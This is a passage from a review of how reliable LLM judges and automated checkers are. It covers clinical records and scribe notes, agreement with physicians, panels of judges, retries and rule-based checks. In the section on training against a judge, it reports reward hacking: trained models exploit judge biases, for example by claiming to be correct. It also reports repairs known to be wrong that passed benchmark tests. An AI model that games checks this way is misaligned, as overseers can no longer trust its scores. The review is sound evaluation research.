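Misreported values were the hardest fault for the judges to catch, and the judges sometimes detected the error but still gave a "safe" verdict. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts and found nine that mentioned a contradiction between the reported value and the record.

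Medical training didn't make the judge safer in this test. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine. Its overall Δ was 0.73, compared with 0.81 for the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size. Nine overdoses are too few to estimate a miss rate, but the result is good reason to test a medical model before preferring it as a judge.

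### What the judges and the rules each caught

Ghafouri also ran the benchmark's grader and the rule-based checker on the same faults. The last column shows how often more than half of the judges flagged the fault:

| Planted fault | Records | Benchmark grader | Rule checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
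| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Decision that ignores the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but never submitted | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong test, drug or referral code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader has the highest total but accepted all 38 records in which the agent ordered treatment without the required laboratory check. It accepted them because it compares answers and orders with what the task calls for, and in these records they matched. It also needs reference solutions, which a hospital wouldn't have for live cases.

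The checker and the majority of judges need no reference solutions, and together they caught 97% of the faults. In every row except misreported values, at least one of the two caught every fault, so the dozen or so faults that both missed must all be misreported values.

The 97% probably overstates how well the combination works. Five of the checker's rules correspond closely to five of the planted fault types, so its perfect scores on those types are weak evidence that it would catch faults nobody anticipated. The checker also couldn't raise a false alarm in this test, because Ghafouri had selected the correct records partly for passing it. The judges individually flagged between 1% and 14% of correct records, and when real faults are rare, false alarms at those rates can outnumber them.

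Paired discrimination also makes the judges look worse on skipped laboratory checks. On average they flagged 95% of the records with this fault, but their Δ for it was at most 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the correct versions.

Some of these faults also occur without being planted. Among 587 ordinary agent runs that the grader had accepted, the checker flagged nine in which the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the result that justified its decision. The patient would not have been harmed in these cases, but the same agent could skip the lookup when the result does call for treatment.

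The study covers one simulated record system, short tasks and one fault per record. Rules set the harm levels, and no clinicians reviewed them. Of the 34 correct records with medication orders, 32 were scripted rather than taken from real agent runs. Ghafouri tested no commercial models as judges, so stronger models might do better on misreported values.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of the scribes' errors. The usual automated check is an LLM judge that reads the transcript and the note. Fox and colleagues tested such judges at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, and have a commercial interest in the result. One of the judges they tested comes from Composo's own product, and they designed the method they recommend. They have released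 the test notes, prompts and verdicts, except for material based on the text of commercial scribes' notes.

The test needed notes that were missing a known fact. Public collections pair consultations with clinicians' notes, but all 98 notes the team examined differed from their transcripts in at least one material way, with an average of about 11 discrepancies per note in one collection and 7 in the other. The team therefore extracted the facts from each transcript, corrected the notes to match, and then removed one fact at a time.

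Removing a fact was difficult because nearly a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Verification failed for 44% of the attempts to remove a fact completely, mostly because the fact still appeared somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. The main test set has 293 notes with an omission, 202 with added or altered content, and 112 correct notes.

Eight judge designs used the same GPT-family model. They differed in whether the prompt asked about completeness as well as accuracy, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it ran once or eight times. On added or altered content, they ranked 0.79 to 0.94 of the pairs correctly. On omissions, the range was 0.50 to 0.63. Three of the designs show the pattern:

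| Design | Altered content, pairs ranked correctly | Omissions, pairs ranked correctly | Notes with omissions flagged | Correct notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, verdict, one run | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy and completeness, verdict, one run | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, eight runs | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Asking the judge about completeness made it flag about four times as many notes with omissions, but also nearly four times as many correct notes.

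Rewording the judge's prompt helped only a little. The prompt for Composo's own judge included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line lowered the share of omissions the judge caught from 16% to 13%, while replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the share to 26%. False alarms stayed at 12% throughout. The team also had software rewrite prompts and keep the versions that scored best, but the gains disappeared on new consultations.

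The gap between altered and missing content also appeared with a Gemini-family judge, which ranked 95–96% of the altered pairs correctly but 55–68% of the omissions. One of its two designs caught about 20% of the omissions with 1–4% false alarms, so the near-chance results on single notes don't apply to every model. The comparison with the GPT model isn't quite fair, because only the Gemini model reasoned before answering.

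On a subset of the notes, reasoning raised one GPT design from 0.57 to 0.67 on omissions. The headline range for omissions therefore describes a judge on a low-compute setting. A gap between altered and missing content remained even when the judge reasoned.

Physicians don't seem to have the same gap, but they also miss many errors. In one study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or false statements.

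### Turning an omission into something to check

A judge can check a false statement in a note against the transcript. An omission leaves nothing in the note to check, so asking "Is anything missing?" doesn't direct the judge to a specific fact the way "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" does.

This may also explain why Ghafouri's judges flagged most skipped laboratory checks, even though these are omissions too. An order for potassium implies that somebody has measured the patient's potassium, so it prompts the judge to look for the measurement. A note that leaves out an allergy contains nothing that would prompt the judge to look for one.

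Fox and colleagues built a check that asks the specific questions:

1. A model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 on average.
2. A further step removes duplicates and unsupported items, and grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A model checks whether the note contains each fact.
4. The check flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

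The list alone accounts for only part of the gain. On 131 notes with omissions that the team had kept out of all prompt optimisation, a judge giving one overall score ranked 0.57 of the pairs correctly. Adding the list to its prompt, while still asking for one score, raised this to 0.63. A simpler version of the check, which goes straight from listing the facts to a verdict on each, reached 0.79. The list therefore accounted for about 0.06 of the 0.22 gain, and the separate verdicts for the rest. This split is rough because the 0.63 comes from a single run.

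The last step, turning the verdicts on individual facts into a decision about the note, also matters. Missing one of 38 expected facts lowers a note's coverage by only 2.6 percentage points. In the test, coverage averaged 95.3% for correct notes and 92.9% for notes with omissions. A coverage threshold that gave 2.1% false alarms caught 7.6% of the omissions. Using the same verdicts, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% at the same false alarm rate.

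A cheaper alternative puts the whole procedure into one prompt, which the optimisation software had written, and lets the model reason at length. It flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10. On the full test set, the two methods performed as follows:

| Method | Omissions caught | Critical omissions caught | False alarms | Cost | What a flag contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% | $0.45 per note | the missing fact and its severity |
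| One prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 per call | a score |

The figures for the single prompt are majority verdicts over three runs, so a team would need three calls to get the same results. Both methods are far better than the original eight designs, but the better one still misses about two fifths of critical omissions, so a pass from either is poor evidence that a note is complete.

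When the removed fact was still fully stated elsewhere in the note, the fact-by-fact check caught none of the 57 cases and the single prompt caught four. The surviving mention was usually under a different heading, so a reader who looks only at the examination findings, for instance, could miss a finding mentioned only in the assessment. Some clinicians would still say that such a note isn't faulty.

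Checking for missing facts also does little to find invented ones, because an invented statement doesn't remove anything from the list. The coverage score from the fact-by-fact check correctly ranked only 66% of the pairs with altered content, below all eight original designs, while the single prompt correctly ranked 98%. A team that uses the coverage score needs a separate check for unsupported statements.

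### From planted omissions to real notes

The error rates changed sharply when the team ran both methods on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. A panel of models had verified an omission in 87 of these notes and found nothing wrong in the other 174. The fact-by-fact check flagged 52% of the notes with omissions and 22% of the cleared notes, while the single prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively.

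Real notes leave out more than one fact, which makes them easier to flag, and some apparent false alarms may be omissions the panel missed. After the team chose a new threshold, the single prompt caught 32% with 5% false alarms. A hospital therefore can't simply apply a threshold set on planted errors to its own notes.

The fact-by-fact check flagged 45 notes that had a verified omission, and in 34 of them it named the omission that the panel had found. The team matched the omissions by their wording rather than having a person compare them.

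The largest gap in the evidence is that no outside clinician has confirmed that the planted omissions would count as documentation failures, and the only physician who reviewed the judges' output is one of the paper's authors. That physician reviewed ten facts the check had graded critical and, without seeing the grades, agreed on only one. After reconsidering them with more context, the physician agreed on six and considered all ten clinically material. The low false-alarm rate depends on those grades, because widening the rule to include supporting facts made it flag 36% of correct notes. The consultations were also acted or scripted, and the team chose the flagging rules for both methods after seeing some of the results.

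### Agreement with physicians

Most studies of clinical judges compare the judge's ratings with physicians' ratings of ordinary AI output, without planted errors, and some report high agreement. *Artificial Authority*, a review, reports that Croxford and colleagues found an intraclass correlation of 0.818 for summaries of patient records, where 1 is perfect agreement. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge put answers to patients' questions about surgery into the same category as physicians 93.1% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.852. In both studies, the judge and the physicians used the same explicit criteria, which probably increased agreement.

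When most of the output is acceptable, a judge can agree with experts often and still catch few errors. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five LLM judges with physicians on 6,853 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so a judge that always did so would agree with them 77% of the time. The larger open models came close to doing this. They agreed with the physicians almost perfectly on criteria the physicians considered met, and very poorly on the rest. GPT-5 erred in the other direction, marking criteria as met nearly 19 percentage points less often than the physicians did.

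Two audits in *npj Digital Medicine* give less favourable results than the high-agreement studies. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six open-weight judges on German documents from one university hospital. When checking letters to cancer patients, the judges caught 13% to 90% of the errors that experts had marked as major or critical, depending on the model and prompt. MedGemma again had the lowest result.

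The judge that caught 90% also had the lowest overall agreement with the experts, because it raised many false alarms. Its agreement coefficient was 0.52, compared with a median of about 0.84 across the judges and prompts. A hospital that chose its judge by agreement alone would have rejected the judge that missed the fewest serious errors.

Other tasks in the audit asked for ratings of summaries. Replacing the experts with a well-performing judge changed 57% of the ratings, mostly in a consistent direction for each criterion, with accuracy rated too high and thoroughness too low. Judges also diverged from the experts most on the items where the experts all agreed, which are the ones where the right rating should be clearest. The samples were small, and the audit left out commercial models because European privacy rules restrict sending patient data to outside servers.

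In the other audit, by Gershon and colleagues (2026), physicians and judges agreed less on clinical reasoning and safety than on criteria about the text itself, according to Ghafouri's summary. An average over all the criteria would hide this difference. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar result from Williams and colleagues, whose best judge reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion.

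Even stronger commercial models need to be validated on the task they will judge. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini with physicians on five tasks. On some tasks, the best model agreed with physicians as well as physicians agreed with one another, but no model did so on all five. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini agreed with physicians 74% of the time, the same rate as between physicians, while Claude and GPT-5 agreed with them only 28–30% of the time. Validating Claude on a task where it did well would not have revealed this. Newer models may have closed some of these gaps, but a team would have to check that on its own task.

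The judge's measured agreement with physicians also depends on which physician sets the standard. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), two physicians reviewed the same 100 answers to questions about patient records. One accepted an answer if its core matched the reference, and the other required complete agreement in substance. The judge's kappa was 0.957 with the strict physician and 0.572 with the lenient one, while the physicians' kappa with each other was 0.559. The strict standard suited that study, which was looking for failures. If the researchers had used only the lenient physician, they would have reported moderate agreement for the same verdicts.

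## Error rates, rare faults and panels of judges

Developers often cite a single figure, such as 85% agreement with human reviewers, to show that an LLM judge is reliable. This figure is poor evidence that the judge finds faults, because two raters who each pass most items will often agree even if neither reads the text.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement that chance alone would produce, pₑ:

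κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Suppose a judge and a human each pass 80% of items. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 64% of items (0.8 × 0.8) and both would fail 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68%. An observed agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.53.

The counts behind that figure show a high miss rate. Out of 200 items, the judge and the human each fail 40, and they disagree on 30. Because both fail the same number, the disagreements must split evenly, 15 each way. The judge therefore passes 15 of the 40 items that the human failed, a miss rate of 37.5%. When faults are rarer, agreement can be high even if the judge catches none of the faults the human finds. If the judge and the human each fail 5 items out of 100 but never the same ones, they still agree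 on 90% of items.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges. On MT-Bench, where experts pick the better of two chatbot answers or call a tie, raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85% and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement. Chance agreement can explain only part of this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. With their own estimate of one third for chance agreement, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Ties probably account for much of the rest, because the raw figure leaves out every comparison that the experts called a tie. A published agreement rate can therefore be high partly because it excludes the hardest cases.

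A judge's rank on one benchmark was also a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges recognise objectively correct answers. (The abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but the results table shows this shift of 15.) A consistent judge can also be inaccurate. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdict when it saw the same pair again, yet it favoured one position, choosing the answer there about 69% of the time even though each answer appeared in both positions. Norman and colleagues turned off reasoning in the models that have it, so some of these judges may do better in normal use.

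Kappa is also flawed, because it changes with the share of faulty items. A judge that catches 85% of faults and raises false alarms on 3% of correct items has a kappa of 0.82 when half the items are faulty, but 0.34 when 1% are. A team needs both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, as *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) recommends in its advice on validating judges against human labels.

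### Judges that accept wrong answers

Reporting a judge's accuracy on valid and invalid output separately shows whether it passes nearly everything. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 LLMs write feedback on 366 faulty student programs and then judge one another's feedback. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but recognised less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would be right 91% of the time while missing three quarters of the invalid feedback.

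Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the most invalid feedback of any judge, catching 53.5% of it, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the test covers one task. Some judges make the opposite error and flag work that is sound, as in Panda's study, where some runs flagged nearly every clean financial statement.

A checker can be more accurate overall and still miss more faults. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether LLMs can find bad items in BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs for testing grammar. A panel of LLMs was 94.9% accurate and a single human 86.9%, but the panel found only 11% of the bad items, while the human found 47%. About 5% of the items were bad, so a checker that flagged nothing would have been about as accurate as the panel.

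### What a flag means when faults are rare

Even a judge with good error rates can produce mostly false alarms. Ghafouri's best judges included one that caught 85% of planted faults and flagged 3% of correct records. Applied to 10,000 outputs, those rates give:

| | 1% of outputs faulty | 5% of outputs faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 100 | 500 |
| Faulty outputs flagged | 85 | 425 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 297 | 285 |
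| Share of flags that are real | 22% | 60% |
| Share of passed outputs that are faulty | 0.16% | 0.81% |

Ghafouri reports that 25% and 63% of flags are real faults, because the unrounded false alarm rate is nearer 2.6% than 3%. Small differences in that rate matter because correct outputs are so numerous. At 1% prevalence, a judge that caught every fault but kept the 3% false alarm rate would raise the share of flags that are real only to 25%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% instead would raise it to 46%.

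The low fault rate in the last row of the table is mostly due to how rare the faults were to begin with. At 1% prevalence, 1% of released outputs would be faulty if nothing were checked. The judge reduces this to 0.16%, but the 15 faulty outputs that remain have been marked as passed, which may discourage anyone from looking at them again.

Reviewers may not agree on which flags are real, either. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written clinical notes, while clinicians found them in only 6.2% of the same notes. If the clinicians were right, at most about a quarter of the flagged notes had real errors. In another study they cite, ten clinicians assessed whether a judge's flags were genuine, and their agreement coefficient was only 0.24. A team therefore has to define what counts as a fault before it can measure either rate.

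### How many planted errors are enough

A team might plant 300 errors, find that its judge catches them all, and conclude that the judge never misses. The test supports a weaker claim. If the true miss rate is p, and the errors are independent of one another, the chance of catching all n errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

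| Planted errors, none missed | Upper 95% limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to the nine overdoses in Ghafouri's study. A judge that caught all nine could still miss more than a quarter of such overdoses. With 300 planted errors, one miss raises the upper limit on the judge's miss rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%. A team that allows for one miss needs about 470 planted errors to support a limit of 1%.

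The n in this formula is the number of faults. If 1% of ordinary summaries are faulty, a team would have to review about 30,000 of them to find 300 faults, which would take clinicians 5,000 hours at the ten minutes per summary that Croxford and colleagues measured. Planting errors avoids most of this work, but the limit then applies only to faults like the planted ones. Three hundred planted errors also count for fewer than 300 if they are small variations on ten sentences, because a judge that misses one version will probably miss the others.

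### Panels of judges

Adding more judges seems an obvious way to catch more faults. If three judges each miss 15% of faults and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two miss the same fault is

3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ = 0.061

so a majority vote misses about 6%. The gain depends on the voting rule and on whether the judges make the same errors. Suppose each judge also raises false alarms on 3% of correct outputs:

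| Rule | Missed, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Missed, identical errors | False alarms, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 15% | 3% | 15% | 3% |
| Flag if two of three flag | 6.1% | 0.3% | 15% | 3% |
| Flag if any one flags | 0.3% | 8.7% | 15% | 3% |

Real panels fall between the two extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine LLMs from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences to label as entailment, contradiction or neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes for k judges:

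k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.39). The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two other collections, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli took the majority label of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. A team also wouldn't know in advance which judge was best. But the nine judges were also worth only about two votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers, where the panel was 92.7% accurate.

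Choosing judges from different developers did little to make their errors independent. The most strongly correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

A different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with Jev, a decision model that returns probabilities instead of text. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the LLM verdicts matched its wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. More expensive LLMs made the same errors.

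Calling one judge several times helps even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated calls to Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model scored 48.2%, compared with 46.3% for a single vote.

Voting can also make a shared error more likely to prevail. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the verdicts of eight LLM judges on answers to mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, instead of a single verdict raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. This happened because a majority vote makes the verdict most judges tend to give more likely to win. On GPQA, a set of hard science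 questions, most judges tended to reject wrong answers, so the same vote cut the share accepted by a quarter.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that combining judges reduced their average bias on sentiment and toxicity ratings, and that adding the second judge produced the largest reduction. When the judges are strong, a panel usually improves detection only slightly. The best of Ghafouri's six judges had a flag rate 0.81 higher on faulty records than on correct ones, and combining all six raised that difference to 0.85. In *SLMJury* (2026), Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava report that a majority vote of three small models added 0.06 percentage points to an accuracy near 89%, and that letting the models debate made them less accurate.

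When missed faults do more harm than false alarms, a team can let a minority of judges block an output. Jain and colleagues found that a simple majority of their 14 judges caught 19.2% of invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when any four judges objected raised this to 30.9%, and the panel still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback. The improvement is worthwhile because it requires no extra model calls, but the panel still missed more than two thirds of the invalid feedback.

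Disagreement within a panel can also help decide which items a person should review. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, studied panels whose majority was wrong on 19% to 37% of items across five benchmarks. They built a risk score from the judges' uncertainty, their disagreement and, where they had the data, how much their answers changed when the order of the options or the rubric changed. Among the half of items with the lowest risk scores, error rates fell to 6% to 24%. The score is useful for ordering a review queue, but even the lowest error rate, 6%, is too high for releasing clinical instructions without human review.

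### Retries

Many systems try again when a judge rejects an output. Suppose a system resubmits the same faulty rewrite ten times and releases it as soon as it passes. If the judge misses the fault 15% of the time, independently on each call, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.85¹⁰ = 0.80

A judge that catches 85% of faults on one call would therefore let this one through four times out of five. Correlated errors help here, because if the judge always returned the same verdict on the same text, the chance of a pass would stay at 15% however often the system submitted it. A simple protection is to store the first verdict and reuse it for identical text, though even a trivial rewording would count as new text.

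Generating a new output after each rejection is different, as *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out, because a new attempt may be correct. The risk then depends on how often the system gets the task right. If b is the chance that an attempt is both wrong and accepted, and s is the chance that an attempt is accepted at all, *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that the output finally released is wrong with probability b/s. With the same 15% misses and 3% false alarms:

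| Attempts the system gets right | Average attempts before a pass | Released outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 2% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 13% |
| 10% | 4.3 | 58% |

When the system usually gets a task wrong, most outputs that pass are faulty, even though the judge is no worse than on other tasks. Needing many attempts to pass is therefore a warning sign, since it suggests that the task is hard. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found that answers to mathematical problems were more often wrong when they took more attempts to pass. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had reported the same for computer programs checked by imperfect tests, and found that extra attempts could do more harm than good once wrong programs carried a penalty.

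Retrying can also replace a correct answer that the judge flagged by mistake. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector flagged 540 of a weak model's answers, of which 473 were wrong. Retrying corrected 58 of the wrong answers but replaced 50 of the 67 correct ones with wrong ones, a net gain of 8. Accurate flags help little if the system can't do better on the second attempt, and a judge that lacks the source can make answers worse, as the revision experiments by Kumar and colleagues showed. Teams should record the number of attempts with each released output, and should send a case to a person after a small fixed number of rejections.

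### Training and selecting against a judge

Developers also use judge scores as rewards in training, so the model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Training can raise the score by improving quality or by exploiting the biases, and developers can't tell which happened from the score alone.

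The inflation can be large. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), some responses produced after training got credit for claiming to be correct. When a judge regraded a set of responses with instructions to ignore such claims and quote supporting text, the mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

Researchers usually look for this problem by scoring the same responses with a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger model from another family that plays no part in training. If the training judge's score rises while the second judge's falls, that points to exploitation, because the two scores would move together if the training judge were only lenient by a constant amount. The second judge is still a model and may share the first one's errors.

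A better judge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the scoring criteria may leave something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trained models did better on the criteria than the versions they started from, but strong judges preferred the original versions when comparing overall quality without the criteria. In the closest case, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons.

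Picking the highest-scoring of many drafts creates similar pressure without any training, because a draft may score highest through a judge's error. Iyengar tested this with a score that combined many judges and reward models. The top-scoring answer was correct on 86–93% of the mathematics problems but on about 43% of GPQA questions, below the 46–49% from accepting answers based on a single judge call.

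Error rates measured on one system's output may also not apply to a stronger system's output. Iyengar also examined programs that failed a thorough set of tests and counted how many had passed a weaker set. The share was 1.5% for programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% for those written by GPT-4o, whose wrong programs were evidently harder to tell from right ones. A team should therefore remeasure its judge's error rates whenever the system being checked changes, and use a different check for release from the one it used in training or selection.

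### Checking one proxy against another

Expert labels are expensive, so some teams validate a judge against another automatic score, such as embedding similarity. This can favour the worse judge. Suppose one judge fails "Administer the study drug" and passes a faithful restatement in different words, while a second judge does the opposite. Similarity is 0.96 for "Administer the study drug" and probably lower for the faithful restatement, so the second judge agrees better with the similarity scores. As *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) notes, embedding metrics still measure how closely a response resembles a reference answer, and a judge is worth paying for mainly where resemblance and correctness differ.

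Agreement with other LLM judges is better evidence but has the same weakness, because the judges share errors. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) treats high agreement among three judges as support for their majority verdict. Yet the strictest judge passed 41.7% of the items and the most lenient 63.5%, and agreement among them can't establish which pass rate is closest to the truth. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges agreed with one another more than with human labels on all seven of their sets of graded ratings. On student essays, agreement averaged 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and people, on a scale similar to kappa.

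Errors can also accumulate along a chain of proxies. If a new judge matches an older one on 95% of items, and the older one matches experts on 95%, the new judge may match the experts on as few as 90%. If 5% of outputs are faulty, the 10% on which the new judge and the experts disagree could include every fault. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) sensibly checks a link in its chain against people. It trains a small judge on labels from a large model, and 3,212 human annotations agreed with those labels 97.5% of the time. Developers of such a judge would still need to know how the other 2.5% divides between missed faults and false alarms.

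Human labels can be a poor standard too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that high agreement means nothing if the people labeling the items had no settled view of them and answered anyway. Where reasonable experts disagree, forcing their ratings into one "correct" label can also lead a team to choose the wrong judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that the usual validation methods could select a judge that performed up to 34% worse than one chosen by methods that allow for such disagreement.

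Planted errors avoid much of this difficulty, because someone who changes "Withhold" to "Administer" knows the right verdict without consulting another judge. For subtler edits, an expert still has to confirm that the change introduced a fault.

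## Rules, lookups, calculations and proofs as binding checks

Planted errors measure how often a check fails. Whether a check should be able to block an output by itself also depends on how it works. A binding check should meet four requirements:

1. Someone has written down the property it tests, such as "the total daily dose is at most 40 mg".
2. The same input always produces the same result.
3. Its users know which outputs and which faults it covers.
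4. It has a defined result for missing data, and that result is not a pass.

A similarity gate meets the second requirement, but it only tests whether a cosine is above some threshold, and nobody needs the text to have that property. An LLM judge's prompt can specify the right property, but repeated calls may return different verdicts, and nobody can list in advance the faults the judge will miss.

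Teams easily overlook the fourth requirement. Suppose a rule limits a drug to 2 mg per kilogram of body weight and the record contains no weight. The check can't pass or fail the dose, but software that releases anything without a recorded failure will release it. *FormaFin* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) describes a checker for loan agreements that returns "undetermined" when the missing figures could put the borrower on either side of a limit. Evaluations also need to count cases without a verdict separately, because a checker that crashes on every wrong answer could otherwise get credit for rejecting them all (Xin, 2026, *Where the Verifier Fails*).

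### What ordinary checks miss

A schema rule fixes the form of an output, for example by requiring a number and a unit from a list, and a range rule limits the value. Both pass 30 mg of the wrong drug if no rule covers the choice of drug. Ghafouri's rule checker had this kind of gap, catching every wrong patient but no wrong codes. *interwhen* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checking code, distinguishes soundness, where the code matches the rule on all inputs, from completeness, where every rule has some code. Tests can reveal unsound code, but someone has to compare the policy with the list of checks to find a rule that has no code.

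An identity lookup confirms that a patient number or drug code exists, and a status lookup confirms that an entry is current. Either can be wrong if its records are incomplete, as the deleted RFC replacements showed. Unless someone is responsible for keeping the record complete, the check should treat "no replacement recorded" differently from "in force". A lookup can also match the wrong entry, such as a real code for a different drug, so the check should compare the name in the record with the name in the text.

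Recomputation repeats a calculation from its inputs, as in the daily-dose example, and fails if the inputs or the formula are wrong. *VerifiQuant* (2026) describes a system that answers financial questions by applying known formulas to figures in a text. The system gave a wrong number for 2.8% of questions, including 1.6% where it gave no warning.

Tests show how a program behaves on the inputs that somebody chose. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers used to train language models. In one study, giving a set of programming problems 80 times as many tests lowered pass rates by up to 19–29%. In another, a program searched for loopholes in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and on 28.5% of the sampled tasks it found a repair that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. When an LLM wrote extra tests to close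 these loopholes, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the correct repair.

### Rules and models as answer checkers

Mathematics is a fairly clean test for comparing rule-based and model-based checkers, because people rarely disagree about whether a final answer is right. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested both kinds on answers from language models. When any of three popular rule-based checkers accepted an answer, the answer was right more than 99% of the time. But these checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and more than 40% on a set of general science questions. Rules have trouble recognizing a correct answer written in a different form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours".

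Many of these false alarms have trivial causes. Xin rewrote correct answers in ways that can't change their value, such as adding a full stop, and four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of the checkers were the same software with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the rewrites.

One of Xin's rule-based checkers also accepted wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it rejected 1,001 when the answer was 1,000 but accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. When the correct answer was 10,000 or more, it accepted every off-by-one answer it judged. This tolerance may be harmless for a measurement, but it would match a patient number to the wrong patient.

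Model-based checkers cope better with unexpected forms but tend to miss more faults. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 mathematics problems:

| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 10.4% | 0% |
| LLM | 16.2% | 33.6% |

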